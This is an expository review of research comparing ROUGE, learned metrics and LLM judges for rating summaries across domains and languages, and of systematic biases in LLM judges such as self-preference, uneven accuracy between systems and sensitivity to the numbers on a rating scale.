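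A checker that reads claims separately can miss errors made by combining true pieces into a false statement. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied summaries made entirely of text copied from news articles. One article mentions that more than 200 climbers have died attempting Mount Everest and, elsewhere, that an expedition isn't the first to try to clean up the rubbish there. A summary joins fragments of these two statements into "More than 200 climbers have died to clean up the trash".

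People found at least one misleading or confusing element in 30% of the 1,600 summaries made from copied fragments, such as a "he" or "that's why" whose original context was missing. FactCC and two other consistency metrics had little or no correlation with these human labels. A checker that verifies claims one at a time would need to rewrite each statement so that it makes sense alone, and the rewriting could repair or hide the error. To check these summaries, a person or model still has to read the whole text.

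## Does the advantage hold for other kinds of summary?

Outside English news, the advantage holds only partly. Prompt-based evaluators agree with people far better than ROUGE does on summaries of customer reviews. On long scientific papers and government reports, ROUGE and learned metrics have often done as well or better. For patents, the published lead depends on the ranking of just five systems. A recent comparison of metrics on conversations and meetings has no human ratings, so it can't show which metrics agree better with people.

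### Seven datasets in one study

In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen and colleagues ran 14 automatic metrics and several prompted models on seven sets of human-rated summaries. Three of the sets cover news, and the others cover scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents. The metrics include readability formulas, ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and learned metrics such as SummaC and BLANC. BLANC scores a summary by how much it helps a language model guess words blanked out of the source.

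Nguyen and colleagues had three open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, rate each summary. They also combined the three ratings by averaging, by majority vote, or by having a fourth model read the ratings and reasons and decide. On SummEval, the majority vote beat every conventional metric on all four dimensions, so their method reproduces the familiar result on news summaries.

All the results are Kendall correlations, but they don't all measure the same thing. The figures for papers, reports and patents differ in steps, which is consistent with ranking whole systems by average score. The Reddit figures evidently come from thousands of individual summaries, which are harder to rank, so a 0.35 on Reddit isn't necessarily worse than a 0.53 on scientific papers.

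The table shows these results alongside four other studies. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) used the same human ratings of papers and reports. *OpinSummEval* (Shen and Wan) covered Yelp reviews. *Summarization Metrics for Spanish and Basque* (Barnes, Perez and colleagues, 2025) collected expert ratings in those two languages. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) compared a language model with physicians on AI-written clinical notes.

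| Summaries and quality | Study | Raters | Best prompt-based | Best reference-based | Best learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, accuracy | Nguyen and colleagues | 3 experts | 0.40 | 0.52 (BERTScore) | 0.70 (SummaC) |
| Scientific papers, coverage | Nguyen and colleagues | 3 experts | 0.53 | 0.52 (METEOR) | 0.58 (BLANC) |
| Scientific papers, relevance* | Gigant and colleagues | Same experts | 0.76 | 0.88 (ROUGE-1) | None suited |
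| Government reports, accuracy | Nguyen and colleagues | 3 experts | 0.66 | 0.33 (BLEU) | 0.52 (SummaC) |
| Government reports, coverage | Nguyen and colleagues | 3 experts | 0.36 | 0.55 (ROUGE-L) | 0.58 (SummaC) |
| Government reports, relevance* | Gigant and colleagues | Same experts | 0.63 | 0.92 (ROUGE-1) | None suited |
| Patents, accuracy | Nguyen and colleagues | 3 master's students | 1.00 | 0.80 (ROUGE-1) | 0.80 (BARTScore) |
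| Reddit posts, accuracy | Nguyen and colleagues | 10 ratings each | 0.35 | 0.29 (BERTScore) | 0.38 (BARTScore) |
| Yelp reviews, average of four qualities | Shen and Wan | 2 annotators | 0.59 | 0.39 (BARTScore, with reference) | 0.66 (BARTScore, from source) |
| Clinical notes, three rubrics† | *Beyond the Individual* | Licensed physicians | 0.66 to 0.86 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Spanish and Basque news, five criteria | Barnes and colleagues | 3 experts | Highest | Lower | Lower |

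*Spearman. †Pearson. The other figures are Kendall correlations, so comparisons make sense only within a row.

Each cell shows the version that turned out best, but a developer has to choose one in advance. The trained version of SummaC has the highest correlation for the accuracy of paper summaries, at 0.70, but a correlation of 0 for the accuracy of patent summaries. The prompted model that has a correlation of 0.66 for the accuracy of government summaries has one of −0.14 for their coverage.

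### Scientific papers and government reports

The ratings of the long-document summaries come from an earlier project. Three experts judged whether each sentence in the summaries was consistent with the source and whether it was relevant. Twelve systems had summarised each document, and Nguyen and colleagues used 17 documents of each kind.

For coverage in summaries of government reports, the prompted models' ratings had almost no positive correlation with the experts'. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.02 across the three single models and three combinations. The 0.36 in the table comes from another version, labelled "micro", which probably rates a summary one sentence at a time, as the experts did. That correlation is still well below ROUGE-L's 0.55.

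Nguyen and colleagues blame the length of the reports, which they put at 27,631 words on average. But their figures look like character counts. They list the one-sentence XSum summaries at 105 words each, which is far too long for a news sentence but about right as a character count. At six characters per word, including the space, the average report would have about 4,600 words, which fits easily within the input limits of all three models.

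Length also can't explain why a prompted model did better than SummaC on accuracy for the same reports. Coverage may be harder to judge in a long text because the judge has to know what matters in the whole report and notice what the summary leaves out, while checking one statement takes only the passages that bear on it. But this doesn't fit the results for scientific papers, where the prompted models were well behind on accuracy and nearly level on coverage. With 12 systems, a Kendall correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significantly different from zero, so some of these contrasts may be noise.

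Gigant and colleagues used a closed model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and still found ROUGE-1 ahead on relevance for both kinds of document. On SummEval, Gemini was ahead, with 0.88 against 0.59 for ROUGE-1. These figures are rough too. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.63 over 12 systems is about 0.1 to 0.9, and the interval for 0.92 is about 0.7 to 0.98.

The two studies disagree about how good ROUGE is. A Spearman correlation of 0.92 normally corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.75, but Nguyen and colleagues report 0.39 for ROUGE-1 on the coverage of government reports, using nearly the same ratings. The most likely reason is that the two studies compared the summaries with different texts. Gigant and colleagues treat ROUGE as a reference-based metric, while Nguyen and colleagues say they focus on evaluation without references and don't specify what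 they compared the summaries with. If they used the source document, their results understate how well ROUGE tracks human judgement when it has a good written reference.

Some evidence from individual summaries points in the same direction. *UniSumEval* (2024), a multi-domain benchmark, compared ROUGE and BERTScore with a variant of G-Eval on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. ROUGE and BERTScore generally agreed with people much less than the G-Eval variant did, but they did about as well in a few domains, including reports and medical literature. This may be because technical terms have few synonyms, so an accurate summary of a technical report is likely to share more important words with the reference than a summary of a news story would. However, that doesn't explain why the benchmark found similar results for science fiction.

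### Patents, legal briefs and computer code

Nguyen and colleagues built the patent set, PatentSumEval, from 30 patents on communication and streaming technology. Six models, from a small patent-trained T5 to GPT-3.5, summarised each patent's abstract and claims. Three master's students in computer science and engineering rated all 180 summaries from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The students had the technical background to follow the patents but weren't patent lawyers.

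The patent summaries contain errors that matter in this field. One patent defines RIBS as "Radio Interface Based Synchronization", but LongT5 turned it into "bribs coordination". Other models copied long phrases without connecting them, or left out important claims.

Two of the combined evaluators ranked the systems on accuracy exactly as the students did. Nguyen and colleagues report this as an improvement of 1.00 over conventional metrics, but only because they left the conventional result blank in that comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, ROUGE-1 has correlations of 0.80 for accuracy, 0.74 for coverage and 0.60 for clarity. The prompted evaluators' correlations are higher by 0.20, 0.21 and 0.35 respectively.

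Even the smaller lead means little. The correlations move in steps of 0.2, as they would if five systems were ranked, although six wrote summaries. Five systems form ten pairs, so a correlation of 0.80 instead of 1.00 means that one pair is in the wrong order. The Flesch Reading Ease formula, which uses only the length of words and sentences, has correlations of −0.80, −0.74 and −0.60. If its scores are reversed, it ranks the systems as well as ROUGE-1 does.

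Nguyen and colleagues suggest that ROUGE works on patents because changing a term can change the scope of a claim, so a good summary keeps the exact words. This explanation is sensible and would also apply to statutes and regulations, but testing it would take many more systems.

In legal writing, it is difficult to find people whose scores can be compared with the evaluator's. In *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write section headings for briefs to the US Supreme Court. Each heading summarises the argument below it in one line. They had OpenAI's o3-mini score the headings from 1 to 5 using published advice on legal writing, and recruited experts to do the same.

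The experts rarely reached a consensus. Some gave reasons that had nothing to do with the heading, and Woo and colleagues suspected that some had used AI tools. A co-author with a relevant background therefore reviewed both the experts' and o3-mini's ratings, and the team concluded that o3-mini was more reliable. They may be right, but the reviewer belonged to the team that designed the evaluator, and the review doesn't show how well independent lawyers would agree with o3-mini. Its reliability matters because the team removed about 43% of the summarisation examples based on its low scores for headings that practising attorneys had written.

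Two studies reach opposite conclusions about short descriptions of computer code. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), conventional metrics clearly beat prompted models, whose correlations with human scores barely reached 0.30 and were sometimes negative. In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025), SWE-Judge, which combines several ways of prompting into one score, beat the other metrics on code summaries, though it did less well on them than on generated or repaired code. A single plain prompt may therefore be a poor test of what language models can do on an unfamiliar kind of summary.

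### Conversations and meetings

In *Reasoning or Not?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how well reasoning and non-reasoning models summarise everyday conversations, customer-service dialogues and meetings. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, BERTScore and other automatic metrics, and had language models rate them. These comparisons don't test any of the scores against human ratings, so they can't show which kind of metric matches human judgement better.

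The question matters because different metrics rank different models first. On product meetings, GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-1 score for answers to specific queries. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest chrF score, which counts shared runs of characters. DeepSeek-V3 came first on COMET, a learned metric designed for translation.

The metrics did agree on the study's main finding, that non-reasoning models wrote better summaries. On SAMSum, a set of messenger chats, DeepSeek-V3 scored 47.2 on ROUGE-1 and its reasoning counterpart, R1, scored 43.9. But metrics that reward similarity to a short reference can all penalise the same wordy style, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

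The interviews and meetings in TofuEval have human labels only for factual errors, so they can't show whether a prompted rating of a meeting summary's relevance or organisation matches human judgement better than ROUGE does.

### Reviews, Reddit posts and hotel descriptions

Outside news, ROUGE fails most clearly on customer reviews. In Shen and Wan's study, 14 systems each summarised 100 sets of eight Yelp reviews. Two annotators rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coverage of the right topics, internal consistency, agreement with the reviewers' opinions, and readability. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.91.

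Word overlap is a poor measure here, since an opinion can be reversed while most of the words stay the same. In one example, the reference advises against a café's gyros because the meat doesn't seem fresh. T5's summary includes "I love pita cafe" and describes the meat as fresh, but its ROUGE-1 score is 34.5, well above the T5 average of 27.1.

ROUGE also fails at ranking systems. The annotators gave GPT-3.5 the highest average on all four qualities, but its ROUGE-1 score ranked twelfth among the 14 systems. Across the four qualities, ROUGE-L's Kendall correlation with the annotators' ratings averaged 0.04 for ranking systems and 0.11 for ranking summaries of the same reviews.

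Prompted models did much better but were not the best overall. For ranking systems, ChatGPT averaged 0.59 when simply asked for a rating, and G-Eval averaged 0.52 on the same GPT-3.5 Turbo model. BARTScore, computed from the reviews to the summary, averaged 0.66. ChatGPT was ahead on readability, while BARTScore had its largest lead on matching the reviewers' opinions. For ranking individual summaries, ChatGPT was slightly ahead of BARTScore, at 0.33 to 0.30.

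BARTScore is biased towards copied text because it scores likelihood. It rated LexRank, which selects whole sentences from the reviews, far above every other system. Annotators liked LexRank too, so the bias did little harm in this set. It could do more harm where copied sentences make a poor summary.

These results date from 2023 and use models that are now old. They also depended heavily on the underlying model. G-Eval averaged only 0.11 for ranking systems when it used text-ada-001, a small OpenAI model. Shen and Wan suspect that the longer prompt with evaluation steps may have hurt G-Eval on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the two prompts also differed in other ways.

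Prompted models had no such advantage on summaries of Reddit posts. Nguyen and colleagues' best prompted evaluator had a correlation with human judgement of 0.36 for coverage, against 0.35 for BERTScore, and 0.20 for coherence, against 0.15 for BARTScore. All eight summarisers were variants trained with reinforcement learning, so their outputs may have been too similar for any metric to distinguish well.

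Hotel descriptions gave the opposite result from Yelp. Schmidtová, Dusek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied "highlights", short texts in which a language model presents a hotel's distinctive features. They asked people to mark statements that the hotel's data didn't support. Simple word overlap correlated at 0.63 with the human judgements, often higher than more complex methods. The language-model judges were unreliable because they marked far too many errors or far too few. A highlight mostly restates database entries, so a word that isn't in the source is quite likely to be an invention, whereas in a free summary of opinions it is often just a paraphrase.

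### Clinical notes

In *Beyond the Individual*, licensed physicians and a language model scored the same AI-written notes using the same three rubrics. Three models each wrote notes for 50 cases from each of two datasets, giving 150 notes per dataset. On ClinicalBench, the Pearson correlation between the physicians' and the language model's scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 depending on the rubric. These correlations are higher than most results on SummEval, but the study doesn't compare the language model with ROUGE or a learned metric.

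Other medical studies are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, reviews several. Croxford and colleagues found high agreement between a language model and people on clinical summaries, but Shi and colleagues found that ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators on real cases. Williams and colleagues tested five models as judges, and even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Pooling the models helped little. *AI Consilium* concludes that developers should check a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since agreement about completeness doesn't guarantee agreement about safety.

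*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents the PDSQI-9, a tested form that physicians can use to rate summaries of patient records. It covers organisation, clarity, accuracy and usefulness, including invented facts and omissions. Junior and senior physicians gave similar scores with it. Scores from a form like this are a more reliable standard for judging an evaluator's ratings than one doctor's general impression.

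*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) directly compared a language-model judge with BERTScore, a reference-based metric, on medical answers rather than summaries. People marked short Arabic answers from several models. Across the models, the judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the human marks, compared with 0.80 for BERTScore. Short answers are mostly right or wrong, so this is an easier test than rating a summary of a patient's record.

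### Languages other than English

The Spanish and Basque study is the closest equivalent to SummEval in other languages. Barnes and colleagues took 45 news articles in each language and collected 2,040 summaries, most of them written by five language models using four prompts. The rest were human-written summaries and the newspapers' subheadings. Expert annotators rated them on SummEval's four dimensions and on whether they answer a journalist's questions (who, what, when, where, why and how).

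Closed commercial models agreed most closely with the experts. Automatic metrics came next, and several did well on particular criteria. Open models did poorly, even though Barnes and colleagues chose judges with strong results in English. A good score on SummEval is therefore a weak reason to trust the same open model in Basque. These results date from early 2025, and newer open models may have narrowed the gap.

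*Beyond N-Grams* (2025) found that word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE agree less reliably with people in fusional languages, in which a single ending can mark several things at once. In Spanish, for example, the ending of *hablo* ("I speak") marks person, number and tense. Changing the subject or tense produces a different word, which ROUGE counts as a miss. The problem was smaller in isolating languages, which have few endings, and in agglutinative ones, which use a separate ending for each meaning.

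*SteerEval* (2026) reports low correlations for language-model judges of summaries across several languages. COMET usually did well, including in German, where the language models were consistently weak. This is surprising because COMET is a much smaller model trained to judge translations. The paper tested the two kinds of metric on slightly different test sets, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

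Rankings can also change from one language to another. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) studied generated dialogues, not summaries, in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. Surface measures of the text stayed stable across the three languages, but the LLM judges' coherence rankings did not. Estonian annotators often found the dialogues logical but unnatural, with phrases that seemed translated from English. An evaluator trained mostly on English could easily miss that fault.

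### Why agreement varies

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested how much language models' agreement with human raters depends on the task. They assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 human-rated datasets with more than 70,000 items, ranging from summaries and translations to recipes, reasoning and toxic messages. They gave 11 models the original instructions for human raters, where these existed, and told the models not to explain their answers. The study doesn't compare the models with ROUGE, but it shows how much one model's agreement with people can vary between tasks.

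GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human judgement was 0.78 for recipes, 0.59 for the NewsRoom news summaries, 0.35 for SummEval and 0.17 for one set of Chinese-to-English translations. The open model Mixtral-8x22B scored much higher on SummEval, at 0.54. No model was best throughout. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 led on grammatical acceptability and wordiness, and two Mixtral models led on coherence and consistency.

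Disagreement among the human raters explains some low scores but not all. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a ceiling for some datasets by comparing single raters with the combined rating. On NewsRoom the ceiling was 0.62, and GPT-4o's ratings matched the group's almost as well as one person's did. On the Topical-Chat replies the ceiling was 0.56, but the best of the six models they list reached only 0.28.

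The criterion being scored seems to matter more than whether the subject is specialised. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, includes a study of headnotes, the short summaries at the top of published court decisions. The LLM judge's overall Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.26. It was 0.27 to 0.30 for concrete legal content, such as the articles of law involved, but 0.07 for clarity and coherence. If a lack of legal knowledge were the main obstacle, one would expect the correlation to be lower for legal content than for clarity. Whether a summary cites an article is a matter of fact, whereas people have different ideas of what makes a legal text clear.

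Rater expertise has a less certain effect. On JUDGE-BENCH's graded tasks, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up, while experts apply stricter standards. But the expert and non-expert ratings come from different datasets, so the tasks differ too. By contrast, on SummEval, where both groups rated the same summaries, Cong and colleagues found much higher agreement with language models when they kept only the expert ratings. Careless non-experts add noise that no evaluator can match, but demanding specialists may also lower agreement by applying standards that aren't in the prompt.

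## Which systematic errors do prompt-based scores make?

Prompt-based evaluators make some errors that don't average out over more texts. They may score machine-written summaries too high, and they rate some systems more accurately than others. A summary's quality on one dimension also affects its score on another. Scores even change with details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the scale starts at 0 or 1. Researchers have tested remedies for most of these faults, but few remove the error completely.

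### G-Eval's own warning

Liu and colleagues raised the first concern about their own method, G-Eval. They took an existing set of news summaries by freelance writers and GPT-3.5, for which human judges had already compared the two kinds. They grouped the comparisons by whether the judges preferred the writer's summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or called a tie. They then scored all the summaries using G-Eval with GPT-4 and averaged the scores within each group.

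The scores partly followed the human judges' preferences, since the writers' summaries scored higher where the judges preferred them than where the judges preferred GPT-3.5's. But GPT-3.5's summaries had the higher average in all three groups, even the one where the judges preferred the writers' summaries. The gaps were small, with all six averages between about 3.75 and 4.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, good summaries are hard to tell apart. Agreement among the human judges had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.07, barely above chance. Second, a model may apply the same criteria when it writes summaries and when it scores them. In that case, developers who train a model on such scores would be optimizing it for the evaluator instead of for readers.

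We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. The judges agreed so little with one another (an alpha of 0.07) that a second panel would have sorted many of the summaries differently. That would explain why the evaluator often disagreed with the judges, but not why it gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher scores in every group. The evaluator could be biased, or GPT-3.5's summaries could be slightly better by the criteria in the prompt. Even if the evaluator is biased, this isn't strictly self-preference, because GPT-4 was scoring another model's text. Liu and colleagues assumed that the two models write alike.

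### Separating self-preference from real quality

A model may score its own text above someone else's because its text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures bias as the score a model gives its own text minus an independent "gold" judgement of the same text.

A judge that misses errors can also appear to prefer its own writing. Suppose the judge wrote candidate B, the bridge summary with the wrong month, and picks it over the editor's correct summary 40% of the time (all figures here are invented). The judge may favour its own writing, or it may just be bad at noticing wrong months. To find out, one could replace B with another model's summary that has the same kind of error. If the judge picks that summary 35% of the time, its own authorship accounts for only 5 of the 40 percentage points.

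Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied this control to four earlier studies of self-preference. For each question that the judge had answered worse than a rival model, they calculated

$$\text{excess} = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}}$$

Here *p*<sub>own</sub> is the probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer over the rival's better one, and *p*<sub>other</sub> is the probability that it votes for a third model's inferior answer over the same better one. These are some of their results on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to chat assistants:

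| Judge | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Most, but not all, of the apparent self-preference disappears. The larger Qwen models voted for their own inferior answers less often, but more of those votes depended on who had written the answer. Across all the experiments, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Having the judges reason step by step did little to reduce the remaining bias.

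Some of the remaining bias may come from information about who the author is. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no right answer, in which models made selections instead of writing text, so writing style couldn't affect the scores. When judges had no information about who had made a selection, self-preference gave way to a small effect in the opposite direction. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled "self" and lower scores to those labelled "other", regardless of who had actually made them.

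Hiding the author's name is therefore an easy precaution, but it may not be enough for written text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges favour their own text merely because it is familiar, in the sense that they assign its words high probabilities. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, even the most familiar texts scored 1.48 for computer code, but only 1.03 for health advice. For code, the figure rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own.

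G-Eval's prompt doesn't say who wrote the text, so authorship labels can't explain what Liu and colleagues found. The later tests compare models with one another, so they don't show how much current evaluators undervalue the work of professional writers. A developer comparing several models can at least avoid using one of them, or a closely related model, as the judge.

### Some systems get more accurate scores than others

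A good overall correlation can hide a serious error about a single system. Suppose an evaluator scores five summarisation systems exactly as people do, except that it marks the best one half a point too low:

| Average score | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Evaluator | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

The evaluator's system-level Pearson correlation is 0.98 because systems P and Q are so far below the rest, yet it ranks the best system, T, third. Scoring more summaries wouldn't correct the ranking if the evaluator marks down all of T's summaries for the same reason.

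Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, tested whether ChatGPT's accuracy on SummEval was uneven. For each of the 12 systems that write their own sentences, they calculated the correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the experts' scores across the system's 100 summaries. For consistency, the correlations differed by up to 0.5 between systems. The typical correlation also varied between the four dimensions.

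Uneven correlations don't necessarily put systems in the wrong order, since random errors largely cancel out over 100 summaries. Shen and colleagues therefore also counted how often each metric picked the same system from a pair as the experts did. The 12 systems form 66 pairs, and the researchers looked separately at the 11 pairs with the closest human scores. These are averages over the four dimensions:

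| Metric | Correct out of 66 pairs | Correct out of the 11 closest |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing (ties allowed) | 22.0 | 3.7 |
| ROUGE-1 | 44.8 | 3.8 |
| BARTScore, trained on news summaries | 51.5 | 7.0 |
| ChatGPT, reason then score | 58.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4, reason then score | 56.0 | 6.8 |

ChatGPT got 89% of all pairs right but only 64% of the close ones, where it did no better than a much smaller trained metric. GPT-4 didn't improve on ChatGPT in this test, although its scores for individual summaries mostly correlated more strongly with the experts' scores.

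Accuracy also fell as the systems improved. Shen and colleagues measured this with a "meta-correlation", the correlation between each system's average human score *Q*<sub>i</sub> and the evaluator's correlation with people on that system, *P*<sub>i</sub>:

$$M = \text{corr}_i\,(Q_i,\, P_i)$$

If an evaluator worked equally well on good and bad systems, Kendall's tau between system quality and the evaluator's performance would be near zero. For ChatGPT, it was −0.64 for consistency and −0.61 for fluency. GPT-4 was closer to zero for consistency, at −0.24, but had a value of −0.85 for relevance.

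This is partly because human scores barely vary when nearly all of a system's summaries deserve a 5 for consistency, which makes it hard for any metric to correlate with them. ROUGE-1's meta-correlation for consistency was also negative, at −0.30, though not significantly so. Whatever the cause, this is a practical problem because developers mostly want to compare good systems with each other.

Shen and colleagues suggest a way to detect unreliable scores without human ratings. The developer scores each system's summaries twice, once by asking for a reason and a score and once by offering five described options to choose from. If the two sets of scores disagree about a system, people should check its scores. Across the 12 systems, agreement between the two formats correlated with the first format's agreement with the experts on consistency (Spearman 0.69) and fluency (0.73). For relevance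 the correlation was only 0.17, so the method doesn't work there. The check cost about two dollars per system in 2023. It identifies doubtful scores but doesn't correct them.

The strongest model in that study was GPT-4, and evidence about 2026 models is less direct. Li and Chaturvedi found in 2026 that a summary's other qualities affect its score on the quality being rated, and that this error is worse for high-quality SummEval texts than for low-quality ones. GPT-5.4 mini also makes this error. Newer models therefore probably still have trouble telling good summaries apart, though this doesn't show how much their accuracy varies between systems.

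### When one quality affects the score for another

An evaluator that lets fluency influence its consistency score will overrate Candidate B, which is fluent but wrong, and underrate a summary that is accurate but clumsy. G-Eval asks about each quality separately to avoid this, but the answers may still not be independent. In one example from Li and Chaturvedi, Llama 3.3 70B was rating a summary's relevance but described the text as disjointed and lacking a clear narrative flow, which is a matter of coherence.

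They measure the problem with CorrGap, which works in four steps:

1. Convert the human scores on each dimension to percentiles, because a 4 for consistency can be a poor score while a 4 for relevance is a good one.
2. For each summary, find the distance between its percentile on the dimension being tested and its average percentile on the others.
3. Among summaries with the same human score on the tested dimension, put the half with the largest distances in an "uneven" group and the rest in an "even" group.
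4. Calculate the evaluator's correlation with human scores in each group and take the difference.

$$\text{CorrGap} = \left|\,\text{corr}_{\text{even}} - \text{corr}_{\text{uneven}}\,\right|$$

The evaluator should do equally well on both groups unless the other qualities influence its scores. If they do, it will do worse on uneven texts such as candidate B, where those qualities push the score in the wrong direction.

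Li and Chaturvedi first tried the measure on FActScore, which checks a text one small statement at a time and so should hardly depend on style. Its consistency gaps were 0.05 to 0.06 with three models, none statistically significant. When the same models wrote an analysis and then rated consistency, the gaps were 0.12 to 0.22, all significant. The human raters agreed with one another about equally well in both groups, so the same confusion in their scores probably doesn't explain the gap.

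Plain G-Eval had a significant gap on all four SummEval dimensions with all seven open models tested. The average gaps ranged from 0.15 to 0.26, which is large given that the models' overall Kendall correlations were between 0.26 and 0.44. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, but it also had the lowest correlation, so it had less accuracy to lose. GPT-5.4 mini, which wrote an analysis first, had a gap of 0.20.

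Telling the model to ignore the other dimensions slightly widened the gap on SummEval for all three models on which Li and Chaturvedi tried it. Their own method, DimCheck, edits the model's written analysis instead. It goes through the other dimensions one by one, deletes remarks that belong to them, and has the model score the summary again using what remains.

| Average CorrGap on SummEval | Analyse, then rate | Told to ignore other qualities | DimCheck |
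|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.300 | 0.305 | 0.279 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.263 | 0.270 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.253 | 0.276 | 0.239 |

DimCheck reduces the gap by 0.014 to 0.040 with little change in overall correlation, but the gap stays significant on all four dimensions. It needs several extra model calls, and it can't correct G-Eval's score-only form because it works by editing a written analysis. When the model writes an analysis before the score, a developer can at least read a sample of the analyses and look for remarks about the wrong quality.

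### The numbers on the scale

Fujinuma's SummEval tests showed that the choice of numbers on a five-point scale can change how well a model agrees with people. The table gives all the Spearman correlations for coherence. The last column shows the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a correction applied.

| Scale | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
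| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.245 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.370 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.355 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.349 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.344 | 0.330 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

Starting the scale at 0 instead of 1 raises Llama's correlation by 0.075, lowers the smaller Qwen model's by 0.125 and barely changes the larger one's. This seems to happen because models output some digits more often than others. On the 2-to-6 scale, the Llama models mostly answered 4, the middle of the scale, and the smaller Qwen models mostly answered 2, the bottom.

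Models from the same family tend to favour the same digit, and the correction uses this. In contrastive decoding, the program runs a small model from the same family on the same prompt and subtracts part of its preference from the main model's:

$$\text{adjusted score of a digit} = \log p_{\text{main}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}$$

The constant *λ* controls how much to subtract. Suppose the main model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 2 and 0.4 to a score of 3, while the small model assigns them 0.6 and 0.2. With *λ* = 0.5, the adjusted values are −0.44 for the 2 and −0.11 for the 3, so the answer changes from 2 to 3. The small model is poor at evaluating summaries, so its probabilities mostly reflect its bias toward answering 2.

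The correction raised Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation by 0.046, with almost all of the gain on the two unusual scales and no useful gain on the 1-to-5 scale. Subtracting the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of a 3-billion one cut the correlation on the 1-to-5 scale from 0.470 to 0.282, presumably because the 7-billion model is often right. The correction also requires the probabilities of both models, so most users would find it easier to try two or three scales on a small set of human-rated texts. Fujinuma tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

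### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested smaller changes to G-Eval's prompts. One version had typos in five words, another had three extra line breaks, and a third replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms. Seven models rated the SummEval summaries with the original prompts and all three variants.

Item response theory comes from exam research, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the summaries take the place of the students and the versions of the prompt take the place of the questions. The model estimates one underlying quality *θ*<sub>j</sub> for each summary *j* from all its ratings:

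$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

For prompt version *p*, *β*<sub>pk</sub> is the quality a summary needs for a 50% chance of scoring at least *k*, and *α*<sub>p</sub> is how sharply the scores distinguish better summaries from worse ones.

The study then calculates two figures. The first measures how much estimated quality varies among summaries with the same score, and how much that variation changes between versions of the prompt. It should stay below 0.10. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between summaries rather than uncertainty. It should be at least 0.7.

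Only 9 of the 28 combinations of model and dimension met both standards, and no model met them on all four dimensions. GPT-4o came closest, with an instability of 0.05 or 0.06 on three dimensions but 0.29 on coherence. GPT-4o mini was very stable on relevance (0.04) and coherence (0.06) but not on fluency (0.60) or consistency (0.92). A developer who checked the prompt on only one dimension could easily misjudge the others.

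The paper describes reliability on SummEval as uniformly high, but four models in its results scored between 0.55 and 0.66 for consistency. The dataset may explain this more than the models do, since most of the summaries are accurate and there is little variation to measure.

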